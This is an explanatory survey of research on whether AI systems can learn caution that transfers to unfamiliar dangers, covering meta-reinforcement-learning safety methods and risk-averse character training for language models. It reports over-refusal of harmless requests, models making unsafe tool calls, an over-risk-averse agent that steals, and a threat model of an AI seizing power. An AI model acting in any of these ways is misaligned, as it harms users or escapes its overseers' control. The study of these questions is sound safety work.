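# Can training across many tasks teach AI systems a caution that carries over to new dangers?

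## What it means for caution to be learned and to transfer

Learned caution is a tendency, acquired in training, to avoid possibly harmful actions, or to check or ask before taking them, without a programmer spelling out each case. It is an open question whether an AI system's learned caution carries over to dangers that were absent from its training. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that learns from experience and then meets snow for the first time. Snow makes the road more dangerous because tyres grip less, and it also makes the road look unlike anything the car has seen, so the car's past experience is the poorest guide just when a mistake would do the most harm. A human driver slows down even without knowing much about snow. The learning algorithms of the time did not learn this kind of caution by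 themselves, though Mohammedalamen and colleagues built one that could in small test problems.

Engineers could program a system to handle snow in advance. Much work on safe learning takes a similar approach, listing the states a system may visit or the actions it may take. But in a setting as varied as a road network, nobody can list every hazard, meaning any state or action that causes harm, whether or not the system has met it before.

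An AI system can learn caution as a specific rule, such as avoiding a particular zone, or as a general disposition, such as slowing down whenever the ground may not hold, whether because of snow, wet leaves or loose gravel. The two can produce identical behaviour on the training tasks. For example, a car trained on snowy roads may have learned to slow down when grip is doubtful, or only when the road is white. Either car does well in snow, but the one that learned the colour rule drives onto black ice at full speed and slows needlessly on pale concrete. Only unfamiliar cases distinguish the rule from the disposition, so the evidence has to come from transfer, meaning behaviour learned on some tasks that appears on tasks absent from training.

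Useful caution avoids real danger without giving up worthwhile actions, so a system that stops, asks or declines when the action was safe has also failed, by being over-cautious. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) want an agent that prefers a sure $40 to a coin flip for $100, but takes the coin flip when the sure payment is only $5. The character description they train on includes the line "I am risk-averse, not timid". Aversion to losing money is narrower than care about harm, but in both cases an agent that turns everything down has not learned to tell danger from safety.

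In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, Anthropic acknowledges that judgment adapts to new situations but is somewhat less predictable than rules, and that firm rules make most sense where errors are severe. Anthropic nonetheless moved from a list of standalone principles to a document that explains its reasons, hoping that models would then generalise to cases the list had missed. New dangers make this trade-off hard because a firm rule is most needed where errors are severe, but nobody will have written one for a danger they didn't foresee.

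### Reward, cost and learning across tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it learns a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that maximizes the total reward. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024) point out in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the method suits problems such as chess, where the goal is clear but the way to reach it is not. The agent learns by trial and error, so its errors can have real consequences if it trains in a real environment.

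Ordinary reinforcement learning yields a policy for one task. Meta-learning trains over many tasks so that the system handles or learns a new one better. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as two nested loops. The inner loop is a learning procedure $f_\theta$ that takes the data $D$ from one task and returns a policy for that task. The outer loop draws tasks $M$ from a task distribution $p(M)$ (the range of tasks, with their frequencies), runs the inner loop on each, and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that the resulting policies earn more:

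$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\,\sum_{k=K}^{H} G(\tau_k)\;\middle|\; f_\theta, M\right]\right]$$

Here $G(\tau_k)$ is the total reward from the $k$-th attempt at the task, with later rewards discounted, $K$ is the first attempt that counts, and $H$ is the last attempt. The choice of $K$ matters a good deal for caution. If early attempts don't count, the outer loop favours inner loops that explore boldly, whereas if $K$ is zero, every early accident lowers the score.

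Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot chef. Learning from scratch in somebody's kitchen would be slow, and the robot's random early movements could hurt someone. A robot that practises across many kitchens can learn beforehand how to explore a new one. However, the outer loop fits the learning procedure to the training kitchens, so the procedure may work poorly in a kitchen unlike any of them. The inner loop need not change the network's weights. In in-context adaptation, the weights stay fixed, and the agent's behaviour changes because its input includes the recorded history of its interactions.

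None of this says where harm enters the calculation. The simplest device is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Grbic and Risi (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts*, note that with too small a penalty the agent learns unsafe actions, and with too large a one it may learn nothing at all. The constrained Markov decision process keeps two accounts instead. After each action the agent receives a reward $r$ and, separately, a cost signal $c$ that reports harm. It must then maximise the first while the total of the second stays within a safety budget $\delta$:

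$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le \delta$$

An electric car, for example, should reach its destination quickly, but it must not use more energy than its battery holds before it gets to the next charging station. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) combines this scheme with in-context adaptation, in which an agent adapts to a new task without changing its weights. The expected cost of each attempt, including the first, should stay within a budget that the user sets. The agent acts more conservatively when the budget is tighter.

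The formula limits only the average cost, so a single attempt can still exceed the budget. Someone must also supply the cost signal, which requires knowing what harm looks like in the new setting.

### How language models learn to refuse

Language models learn much of their visible caution another way. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and train it further to imitate good answers. They include some harmful requests paired with refusals among the ordinary examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that when these pairs make up about 5% of the training examples, that is often enough to produce safe answers to about 95% of harmful prompts. A stage of reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own answers and a grader rewards it for complying with harmless requests and refusing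 harmful ones.

Such a large effect from so few examples already looks like transfer, but the model may be learning to respond to the wording of a request more than to its danger. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a 2025 OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, describes two prompts given to the company's o3 model. Both asked for the same technical figures for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt written in dry, technical language and refused the one that opened by stating the aim.

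Yuan and colleagues therefore moved the target from the request to the answer. A grader scores each answer for safety, $s$, and for helpfulness, $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is the product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A clear violation scores zero no matter how useful it is, and a curt refusal scores low no matter how safe it is, so harm and over-caution both lower the same score. Developers now report results on both together. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding needless refusals.

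### Four levels of novelty

How much a successful transfer proves depends on how new the hazard was. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, adopts a scheme from SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA. The scheme sorts novelty by what has changed: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, environments, goals or events. For caution, it matters more what the agent already knows about the harm and whether it survives finding out the rest, and sorting hazards this way gives four levels of novelty.

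| Level | What is new | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal, among the same hazards | Someone cooks an unfamiliar dish in their own kitchen |
| 2 | The place or amount of a known kind of hazard | A guest feels for the stairs in a strange house at night |
| 3 | The kind of hazard, where contact hurts but teaches | A child touches a nettle |
| 4 | The kind of hazard, where the first contact is irreversible | A visitor from a hot country walks out onto thin lake ice |

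Research settings fall along the same scale. Grbic and Risi train an agent to reach different targets on a flat map with four no-go areas. They explicitly assume that the hazardous states are the same in every task, which puts their experiment at level 1. Moeini and colleagues work at level 2. In one of their tests, a nine-by-nine grid holds, for instance, 25 obstacles that the agent cannot see, and the agent receives a penalty of 1 each time it steps on one. The obstacles cluster near the centre during training and near the edges in the test. This shift is harder than training on the black squares of a chessboard and testing on the white ones, where interpolating between neighbouring squares can be enough.

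Snow can be a level 3 or a level 4 danger, depending partly on the agent's own conduct. A small skid at walking pace teaches a driver something about grip (level 3), while the same skid on a motorway may kill the driver (level 4). A general habit of slowing down in strange conditions can therefore let an agent survive, and learn from, a first encounter that would otherwise be fatal.

At level 4, trial and error in the new setting fails because the first error is irreversible, so the agent cannot try again. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) reduces this difficulty to the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent faces two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience tells it which is which. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming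 that every error is recoverable, or that the agent periodically returns to the start. These assumptions let good actions later make up for bad ones early, but they do not hold for dangers such as a car crash.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, build this into the arithmetic. Let $\mu_t$ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through $T$ steps is then a product, not a sum:

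$$\mu_1 \times \mu_2 \times \cdots \times \mu_T$$

An agent that is 99% safe at each of 100 steps has about a 37% chance of surviving all of them, even though it would score 99 out of 100 if the steps were added up.

Developers can still use trial and error in a safer setting, such as a simulator where a car can crash thousands of times before the system applies what it learned on a real road. But a simulator contains only the hazards that somebody thought to build into it. If a kind of hazard was absent from all of an agent's training, the agent has to recognize the danger by its resemblance to earlier ones or be warned by someone who knows better.

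Access to a knowledgeable helper does not fully solve the problem. Plaut, Zhu and Russell study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do, and they assume that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. They prove that, in general, such an agent either keeps asking at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor could avoid one with certainty. They avoid this by requiring the mentor's policy to belong to a class that an agent could learn if no catastrophe were possible. Their algorithm then asks less and less often while its added risk, compared with the mentor's, shrinks towards zero. This result relies heavily on the assumption about similar situations, which already amounts to assuming that safety transfers between them.

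A hazard can also be familiar while the agent's way of acting on it is new. This second dimension, separate from the four levels, arises whenever developers give tools to a language model that learned to refuse in conversation. A tool is a function the model can call, for instance to send a wire transfer or change a student's grade. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched requests with and without tools. Under ordinary prompting, each model made an unsafe tool call on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. Models with tools still respond differently to harmful and harmless requests, though. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), three commercial models made a tool call on 21% to 44% of harmful requests, compared with 93% to 99% of benign ones.

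### Four views of what training leaves behind

Researchers disagree about how far learned caution can transfer along either dimension, and about what kind of training would make it transfer furthest. Grbic and Risi represent the view that trial and error across many tasks can itself instil caution, much as evolution gave animals fears they did not learn in their own lives. Dhoot and colleagues favour training on a described character, because a model can work out what the description implies in situations nobody listed. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, argue that learned safety tends not to generalise beyond its training tasks, even where the skill of carrying out the task does. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, help to support the view that caution should rest on noticing unfamiliarity,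 so that an agent that detects a gap in its knowledge can fall back on an action such as stopping or asking for help.

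## The case that trial and error across many tasks instils caution

Trial and error within a single life is a poor way for an animal to learn about snakes, because the first error may kill it. Natural selection works across generations. Animals that happened to keep their distance from snakes left more offspring, and their descendants keep their distance without having to be bitten first. *Catch me if you can*, a paper on how free-living mice dodge pursuers, points out that laboratory mice commonly freeze at the smell of a predator even if neither they nor their parents have ever met one.

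Grbic and Risi proposed in 2020 that meta-learning could do something similar for machines, with an outer loop that acts like evolution and an inner loop that acts like a lifetime. The learners practise in a simulator, where they still have accidents. Those that run into hazards get low scores, so the outer loop replaces them with learners that practise more carefully. Because the tasks differ, no single memorised route scores well on all of them, and the behaviour that survives has to be useful across the range.

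The same pressure should work against timidity. *A simple threat-detection strategy in mice* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes avoiding danger and reaching resources as conflicting basic instincts, so an animal has to tell an approaching threat from a harmless cue. A mouse that never left its burrow would starve. Likewise, an outer loop that rewards both reaching the goal and staying out of trouble should weed out agents that stay safe by doing nothing. We can check this in the experiments, since most report both safety and success at the task.

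### Evolved instincts

Grbic and Risi split their agent into two neural networks. The policy network learns the task at hand by ordinary reinforcement learning, which involves trying out noisy actions. The instinct network does not change at all during the agent's lifetime. It receives the same observations and produces an action of its own, $a_i$, together with a suppression signal $s$, which has one value between 0 and 1 for each direction of movement. The agent then carries out a blend of the two networks' actions:

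$$a_f = s \odot a_p + (1 - s) \odot a_i$$

Here $a_p$ is the policy's action and $\odot$ means multiplying number by number. Where $s$ is 1 the policy has full control, and where $s$ is 0 the instinct takes over. (The name is confusing, since a high suppression signal suppresses nothing.)

Suppose the policy proposes moving 0.10 to the right and 0.02 upwards, with a hazard on the right. The instinct outputs $s = (0.2, 0.9)$ and $a_i = (-0.05, 0.06)$. The sideways movement becomes $0.2 \times 0.10 + 0.8 \times (-0.05) = -0.02$, so the agent backs away slightly from the hazard. The upward movement becomes $0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.024$, so it continues upwards.

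The outer loop is a genetic algorithm. It lets each of 480 agents practise on four tasks, copies the best tenth with small random changes, and repeats. It discards what the agents learned in practice and passes only the starting weights, the learning rate and the instinct to the next generation. An agent's score adds the reward from a final attempt, made after learning, to the penalties for every hazard it entered while practising. The score directly favours careful exploration, because accidents count from the first step but progress towards the goal counts only at the end.

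The test uses the flat map with four hazard areas that the agent should avoid. The agent starts in the centre and has to reach one of four goals, which it cannot see and can find only through changes in its reward. Eight range-finders measure how close the hazards are. The agent loses 10 points for each step inside a hazard, far more than for a step spent away from the goal. In the evolutionary run that Grbic and Risi describe in detail, the agents therefore learned to avoid hazards first, and learned to reach goals only in later generations.

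After evolution, each agent got about 4,000 steps of practice and a single update to its policy. These are the averages over 20 repetitions:

| Agent | Hazard violations | Distance score (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy with evolved instinct | 0.05 | −3.9 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct | 0.03 | −11.3 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 75.9 | −13.3 |
| Evolved policy, instinct switched off | 8.6 | −8.2 |
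| Evolved instinct, random policy | 33.4 | −13.7 |

The large gap between 0.05 and 75.9 overstates the instinct's benefit, because the plain learner had no earlier training. Meta-learning without an instinct is a fairer comparison, and it was just as safe but did poorly at reaching the goals. If the distance score adds up the distance at each of an attempt's 20 steps, as the reward does, an agent that never left the centre would score about −12.7. The average of −11.3 is only slightly better, though the repetitions varied widely. The outer loop could therefore produce avoidance without an instinct network, but with most of the task left undone.

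Of the two mixed agents, the one that kept the evolved policy but had its instinct switched off still had far fewer violations than a plain learner, so some of the caution was in the policy itself. The other paired the instinct with a random policy, which cut violations by more than half but still left 33.4. The instinct had evolved alongside a policy that behaved in a particular way near hazards, and it could not fully protect a learner that behaved differently.

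A network that stays fixed for life also differs from a real instinct, which experience can overrule. In *Threat history controls flexible escape behavior in mice*, researchers showed mice a series of 24 harmless looming dark shapes. When a test shape appeared afterwards, the mice fled in only 6 of 177 trials. An agent with a fixed instinct can correct a false alarm only by learning a policy that works around it.

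### One training task instead of many

Nested loops take a lot of computation. With 480 agents, four tasks and 2,000 steps of practice per task, each generation takes nearly four million steps, even on a very simple map. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, Grbic and Risi (2021) therefore dropped the outer loop and trained an instinct on a single task. They used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks that OpenAI built for studying safe exploration.

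They first trained a policy to reach a goal on a map with no hazards. Then they froze that policy, laid 24 hazards across the map in a grid, and trained an instinct to keep this competent but reckless policy out of trouble. At each step the instinct earned

$$r = (1 - hH)\, m \, r_t \, D$$

where $r_t$ is the agent's progress towards the goal, $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and $m$ is the share of control that the instinct leaves to the policy. $H$ and $D$ are constants, which Grbic and Risi set to 100 and 15. Progress of 0.01 outside a hazard earns the instinct 0.15 if it leaves the policy alone, but only 0.075 if it takes half the control. The same progress inside a hazard, with the policy in full control, loses 14.85. The factor $m$ thus puts a price on needless intervention.

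This instinct also takes the policy's proposed action as input, because it has to protect policies it was not trained with. Grbic and Risi attached it to a new, random policy and had that policy learn two other tasks. In one, the agent must press the correct one of four buttons among eight scattered hazards. In the other, it must cross a field of 20 hazards and then push a box to a goal. For comparison, they trained one learner from scratch and another that had practised on the first task without an instinct.

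On the button task, the protected learner had a median of 608 collisions in a training run of 300 rounds with 215 episodes each, or about one collision per hundred episodes. The other two learners collided far more often. On the box task, their collisions spiked early in training, while the protected learner avoided the hazards almost completely. Avoiding hazards slightly lowered its score on the button task, where it moved more carefully and seems to have sometimes got stuck when hazards lay between it and the correct button. On the box task, its typical score was similar to the others'.

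These results are good evidence that a learned sense of danger can carry over from one task to another, at least when hazards look the same to the agent's sensors in both, as Grbic and Risi assume. But they weaken the claim that many tasks are needed, because even the rival agent, which had practised on one task and had no instinct, kept a good deal of its avoidance in the new task. The number of tasks matters more when the connection between actions and accidents changes from one setting to the next.

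### Learning to estimate danger

Robots often face that kind of change, as when a battery weakens or a joint wears out and a movement that was safe yesterday tips the robot over. In *MESA*, Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) trained an estimator of danger for such cases. An agent must see plenty of unsafe behaviour to learn how to be safe, but it is unsafe for the agent to produce that behaviour itself, so they used records from other settings, such as the accident logs of earlier robots.

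The estimator predicts how likely the agent is to have an accident if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then carries on as usual:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t)\right]$$

$C$ is 1 in a state that counts as an accident and 0 otherwise. An accident ends the episode, so at most one term in the sum is above zero. The total is the probability of an accident, with later accidents given less weight because the discount $\gamma$ is below 1.

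MESA works in three phases. The first uses model-agnostic meta-learning, or MAML, a widely used method in which the outer loop looks for good starting weights. If $L_i$ is the estimator's error on the records from environment $i$, the method seeks weights $\psi$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_i\left[L_i\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla L_i(\psi)\big)\right]$$

The expression inside the brackets is the error *after* one learning step of size $\alpha$. The starting weights don't have to be accurate in any one environment, as long as a little data from an environment makes them accurate there. In the second phase, the estimator takes a few such steps on a set of records from the new environment, 10 to 100 times smaller than each training set. In the third phase, the agent starts learning its task there. Whenever the estimated danger of its next action exceeds a threshold, a recovery policy trained to lower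 that estimate takes over.

Many of the records show accidents, so the estimator overestimates danger at first, and does so less as the agent gains its own experience. It makes sense to err on the side of caution while the agent has little experience.

Luo and colleagues tested this in five simulated settings. In two of them, robots had to run with one joint disabled. HalfCheetah, which has two legs, must not hit its head on the floor, and Ant, which has four, must keep its body off the ground. MESA had up to half as many violations as earlier methods, without performing worse on the task. CARL, an earlier method that acts more cautiously where its predictions are uncertain, also kept the two robots fairly safe, but mainly because they made little progress.

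A simpler method did nearly as well in the two navigation settings. It trained one estimator on all the training records, then adjusted it with the new data. Luo and colleagues suggest that the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour moved little between navigation environments, so an averaged estimator was good enough. The boundary moved a lot with the damaged robots, and meta-learning had a clear advantage there. It kept that advantage when the training records covered only dead joints and the test robot had joints running at 50% to 95% of their power.

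MESA's main weakness is the data it needs from the new environment. For HalfCheetah it used 40,000 steps, of which about 2,400 were violations. A quarter as much data, ten episodes, worked nearly as well, but an eighth gave worse results. For Ant, 11,200 of the 40,000 steps were violations. Some agent must therefore have many accidents in the new setting before MESA can prevent more, which is acceptable for a robot that falls over in a laboratory but not for a car on a motorway.

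### Adapting within a budget

SCARED, a method Moeini and colleagues presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, needs no such records in advance. It adapts in context, so training has to produce a network that can use the history of its own attempts to increase its reward without exceeding its safety budget.

The usual way to enforce a budget is to subtract the cost from the reward, multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$ that rises when the agent overspends. A separate weight for each attempt would require fixing the number of attempts beforehand, and the weights for later attempts would update less often, which makes training unstable. A single ordinary weight for all attempts would keep penalising those that were already within budget. Moeini and colleagues keep the single weight but apply it only to overspending. If $g_k$ is the expected cost of attempt $k$ minus the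 budget, training alternates between two steps:

$$\pi \leftarrow \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_k G(\tau_k)\right] - \lambda \sum_k \max(g_k, 0)$$

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta \max_k g_k\right)$$

The first step looks for the policy with the best total reward after penalties. The second adjusts the penalty weight $\lambda$ by an amount that depends on the worst attempt, scaled by a small step size $\eta$. With a budget of 5 and three attempts expected to cost 9, 6 and 3, the overspending is 4, 1 and 0. The penalty is the total overspending times the weight, or $5\lambda$, and $\lambda$ then rises by $4\eta$ because the worst attempt overspent by 4. The 2 points left unspent on the third attempt do not offset the overspending on the first, so an agent cannot make up for reckless early exploration by being careful later. Moeini and colleagues prove that, under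 certain assumptions, the policies at which this procedure can settle are exactly the best ones that respect the budget, but they do not prove that it always settles.

The network also receives the remaining budget as an input. The budget starts each attempt at the value the user sets and falls with every cost the agent incurs. During training, each task gets a random starting budget, so the network trains on budgets ranging from ample to nearly spent and can learn different behaviour for each.

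On the grid, and in two similar navigation tasks with simulated robots, obstacles tend to be near the centre in training and near the edge in testing. The chance of an obstacle at distance $d$ from the centre is proportional to $e^{-d/2}$ in training and to $e^{d/2}$ in testing. A square four steps from the centre is therefore about a seventh as likely as the centre to hold an obstacle in training, and about seven times as likely in testing. The agent always starts in the centre, and the goals, which it cannot see either, move outwards in the same way. In two further tests, HalfCheetah and Ant, the agent is given velocity targets that it did not train on.

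In all five settings, SCARED's rewards rose and its costs fell as its history grew. Moeini and colleagues compared it with two meta-learning methods that update their weights during the test. MAML with a penalty for costs failed to become both safe and successful. SafeMeta, which was designed to guarantee safety throughout adaptation, earned higher rewards with the running robots but did not reduce its violations. Neither method changed its behaviour when the cost budget changed, whereas SCARED earned more with a larger budget and stayed within the limit in nearly all of its attempts.

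Moeini and colleagues attribute the difference to memory. SCARED can look back at exactly where earlier attempts went wrong, whereas the other two keep only the effect of those attempts on their weights. If so, the experiment is partly a test of how well an agent remembers hazards it has already touched. Caution before the first contact shows up only in how the agent explores, and the best sign of it is that an agent with a small budget explores less boldly from the start.

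### Checking each action

SCARED's network may still choose an action that would exceed the remaining budget, because nothing checks the action's likely cost against it. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, May 2026) adds such a check, called a shield. Several separately initialised models predict the future cost of each candidate action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. If that prediction is within the remaining budget, the shield leaves the action's probability weight unchanged. If it exceeds the budget by an amount $x$, the shield multiplies the weight by $e^{-x}$. With 2 points of budget left, an action with a predicted cost of 4 keeps about 14% of its weight. The network can still choose that action, so the shield does not guarantee safety.

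On the grid, the shield raised SCARED's average reward from 0.62 to 0.90 and cut its average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. With Ant, the reward rose from 247.8 to 324.4 and the cost fell from 1.34 to 0.34. In the robot navigation tasks, the shielded agent had higher costs in its first attempts and lower ones afterwards. So greater safety did not reduce success in these settings, perhaps because an agent that can judge how much risk it can take has less need to hold back.

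In HalfCheetah, by contrast, the shield cut the average cost from 1.84 to 0.35 but reduced the reward by 39%. The shield's model also made its largest prediction errors in this setting, which Kwon and colleagues offer as a plausible explanation for the drop in reward. A shield that relies on the worst-case prediction of an inaccurate model will rule out many safe actions.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, November 2026) studies a related approach, in which a network learns to adapt by imitating the records of another learner, its teacher. In earlier tests, this approach had never earned a positive total with the running robots. The researchers replaced the original teacher with one that explores more when its budget is ample and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost. Networks that imitated this new teacher earned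 206.7 with HalfCheetah and 350.9 with Ant. Careful exploration can thus come from imitation as well as from an agent's own trial and error, although the researchers had to design the careful teacher separately for each environment.

They then added a penalty weight that rises during the test whenever an attempt goes over budget. The resulting method had a lower average cost in all five settings and a lower final reward in four. But with HalfCheetah, it went over budget in 15.8% of attempts, compared with 12.3% for the version without this weight, despite its lower average cost. With Ant, it went over budget about half as often, but by twice as much each time. So a method can have a low average cost and still go over budget often, or rarely but severely. Average costs are the main evidence for SCARED and its shield.

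*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) requires safety in every state the agent visits, rather than on average. The agent estimates the probability that it will never enter an unsafe state, given both where it is and what it believes about its current task. When the estimate falls too low, a second policy, trained only for safety, takes over. The agent's beliefs matter because the same position can be safe if it knows which task it faces and dangerous if it does not. In theory, an ideal meta-trained agent would similarly weigh all the tasks it might be facing.

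Li and colleagues trained HalfCheetah to run at 100 different target speeds between 0 and 3, with a safety limit of 1.5, and tested it on 30 new targets. Violations stayed near zero. When the target was below the limit, the agent did about as well as an unconstrained agent, and when the target was above it, the agent gave up reward to stay safe. A version that enforced the safety constraint only on average had fewer violations than the unconstrained agent but did not come close to zero. Other work seeks formal guarantees. *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (2026) requires every policy the agent tries in the new task to respect the safety limit.

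### What the holders may fairly claim

Supporters of this view can fairly claim that training across tasks changes how an agent *learns* as well as what it knows. Agents trained this way had fewer accidents while still learning an unfamiliar task, which is when ordinary reinforcement learning does most of its damage. They often managed this without giving up the task, and SCARED let users set how careful the agent should be. But meta-learning without an instinct achieved little on the flat map, and the shield substantially reduced HalfCheetah's reward, so the hope that an outer loop would remove timidity has held up only in part.

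The comparison with evolution supports a weaker claim than it first appears to. Natural selection works without anyone labelling the hazards, because an animal that dies leaves no more offspring, whatever killed it. These agents, however, all learned from a penalty or cost signal that a person defined, and Moeini and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove the risk from hazards that nobody has modelled. The experiments also took place in small simulated worlds that together included only a handful of hazard types, whereas animals inherit fears shaped by many kinds of danger over a very long history. It is reasonable to hope that a much wider range of training hazards would produce broader caution, but these experiments did not test that.

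## The case that language models can be given a cautious character

The simulated agents started with no knowledge of danger, but a language model learns a good deal about it before any safety training. It is trained to predict an enormous amount of human writing, including accident reports, safety manuals and stories about people who walked onto thin ice. That writing covers many more kinds of hazard than any simulator, and it shows how careful people behave around them. Supporters of character training therefore think developers don't have to build caution from nothing. In their view, once developers settle what kind of agent the model is, it can work out how such an agent would act in a new case.

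Dhoot and colleagues explain why a description might do this better than a rule. They draw on the "persona selection" account of language models, in which a model that has learned to predict text can write as many different characters, and later training narrows down which one it adopts. On this account, "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the character and so bears on everything it does, while a rule like "Whenever X, I do Y" covers only X.

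Developers have trained models on written principles for some years. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, AI feedback guided by written principles replaced human demonstrations. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, a model learns to reason explicitly over a written specification. To test how far a trait described in writing carries over to new situations, though, researchers need a trait that implies a definite right answer in each one, including those where the right answer is to take the risk.

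### How much caution is right

Attitudes to money meet this requirement. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be averse to gambling with their own resources, as a second line of defence in case a system ends up with goals its developers did not intend. Such a system might try to seize power because it has little to lose. But if extra resources quickly lost their value to it, it would prefer a small, reliable wage to a slim chance of gaining everything. Thornley also co-authored the two experiments that test the idea.

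Thornley and MacAskill recommend a particular attitude called constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. An agent with this attitude values a change of $x$ dollars in its wealth at

$$u(x) = -e^{-\alpha x}$$

where a larger coefficient $\alpha$ means more aversion to risk. The agent picks the option with the highest average $u$. The sure payment that it finds exactly as good as a gamble $X$ is the gamble's certainty equivalent:

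$$\text{CE}(X) = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\alpha X}\right]$$

Both experiments use $\alpha = 0.01$ per dollar. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, the average of $e^{-1}$ and $e^{0}$ is 0.684, so the certainty equivalent is $-100 \times \ln 0.684$, or about $38. The agent therefore prefers a sure $40, even though the gamble pays $50 on average. For a 75% chance of $600, the average is $0.75e^{-6} + 0.25$, or about 0.252, and the certainty equivalent is about $138, so the agent takes that gamble over a sure $5.

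The word "constant" means that the agent's wealth doesn't affect its choices. It chooses the same way with $10 in the bank as with $10 million, so a trainer can mark its choices right or wrong without knowing what it owns or expects to earn. Since $u$ also never rises above zero, a 50% chance of any prize, however large, is worth at most about $69 to the agent. Thornley and MacAskill calculate that this agent would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. They admit that this looks a little silly, but it is what makes the agent cheap to pay.

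More risk aversion can make an agent less safe. Suppose an agent can either do honest work for a 51% chance of receiving $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. At $\alpha = 0.01$, it does the work. At $\alpha = 0.10$, the honest offer is worth only about $7 to it and the theft nearly $10, so it steals. An over-cautious agent in this setting will steal as well as miss opportunities, because it prefers a small, nearly certain gain to a larger, uncertain one even when the small gain is stolen.

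### From small stakes to enormous ones

Developers can't offer an AI system real chances to take over the world and then correct its choices, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that its caution carries over. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether this happens in Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. They trained it on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and then tested it on gambles with astronomically large ones. Each question had a "cooperate" option, which a CARA agent would choose, and a riskier option with a higher average payoff.

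Before training, the model cooperated in about 2% of the astronomical gambles. Fine-tuning on worked answers raised this to around 70%, as did a variant called tie training, in which some practice questions had two or more equally good options. Training on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation, or DPO) raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs, raised it to 39%. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, but they do not consider the behaviour consistent enough to serve as a failsafe, because even the best versions gambled about 30% of the time.

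The risk aversion carried over, at least in part, across 98 orders of magnitude, but this is less demanding than the range suggests. For an agent with $\alpha = 0.01$, a gain of $1,000 and a gain of $10^{70}$ dollars are practically the same, because $u$ is close to zero for both. The right choice depends almost entirely on how likely the bad outcomes are. This tests whether a model can resist a very large possible gain, but not whether it can recognise a new kind of danger.

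The test questions also looked much like the training questions. Both listed options with their probabilities stated, so a model could do well by learning a rule for that format.

### Training on a description

Dhoot and colleagues still used the questions as a test but removed the menus from the training. They wrote a constitution, a short list of first-person statements about the agent's attitude to risk and resources. Its eight core traits include being content with enough, accepting small risks that are clearly worthwhile, and writing out the calculation before choosing between gambles. They made twelve versions, which differed in the number of worked examples, the phrasing, and whether they included a table of values from the utility curve.

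They then transferred the constitution into the model by distillation. The teacher is a copy of the model that has the constitution in its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The student is the same model without the constitution. The student answers an open question, for example whether to leave a stable job for one that pays 20% more but is less secure. The teacher writes nothing. It only assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that the student wrote, and training compares the two models' probabilities:

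$$\hat r_t = \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})$$

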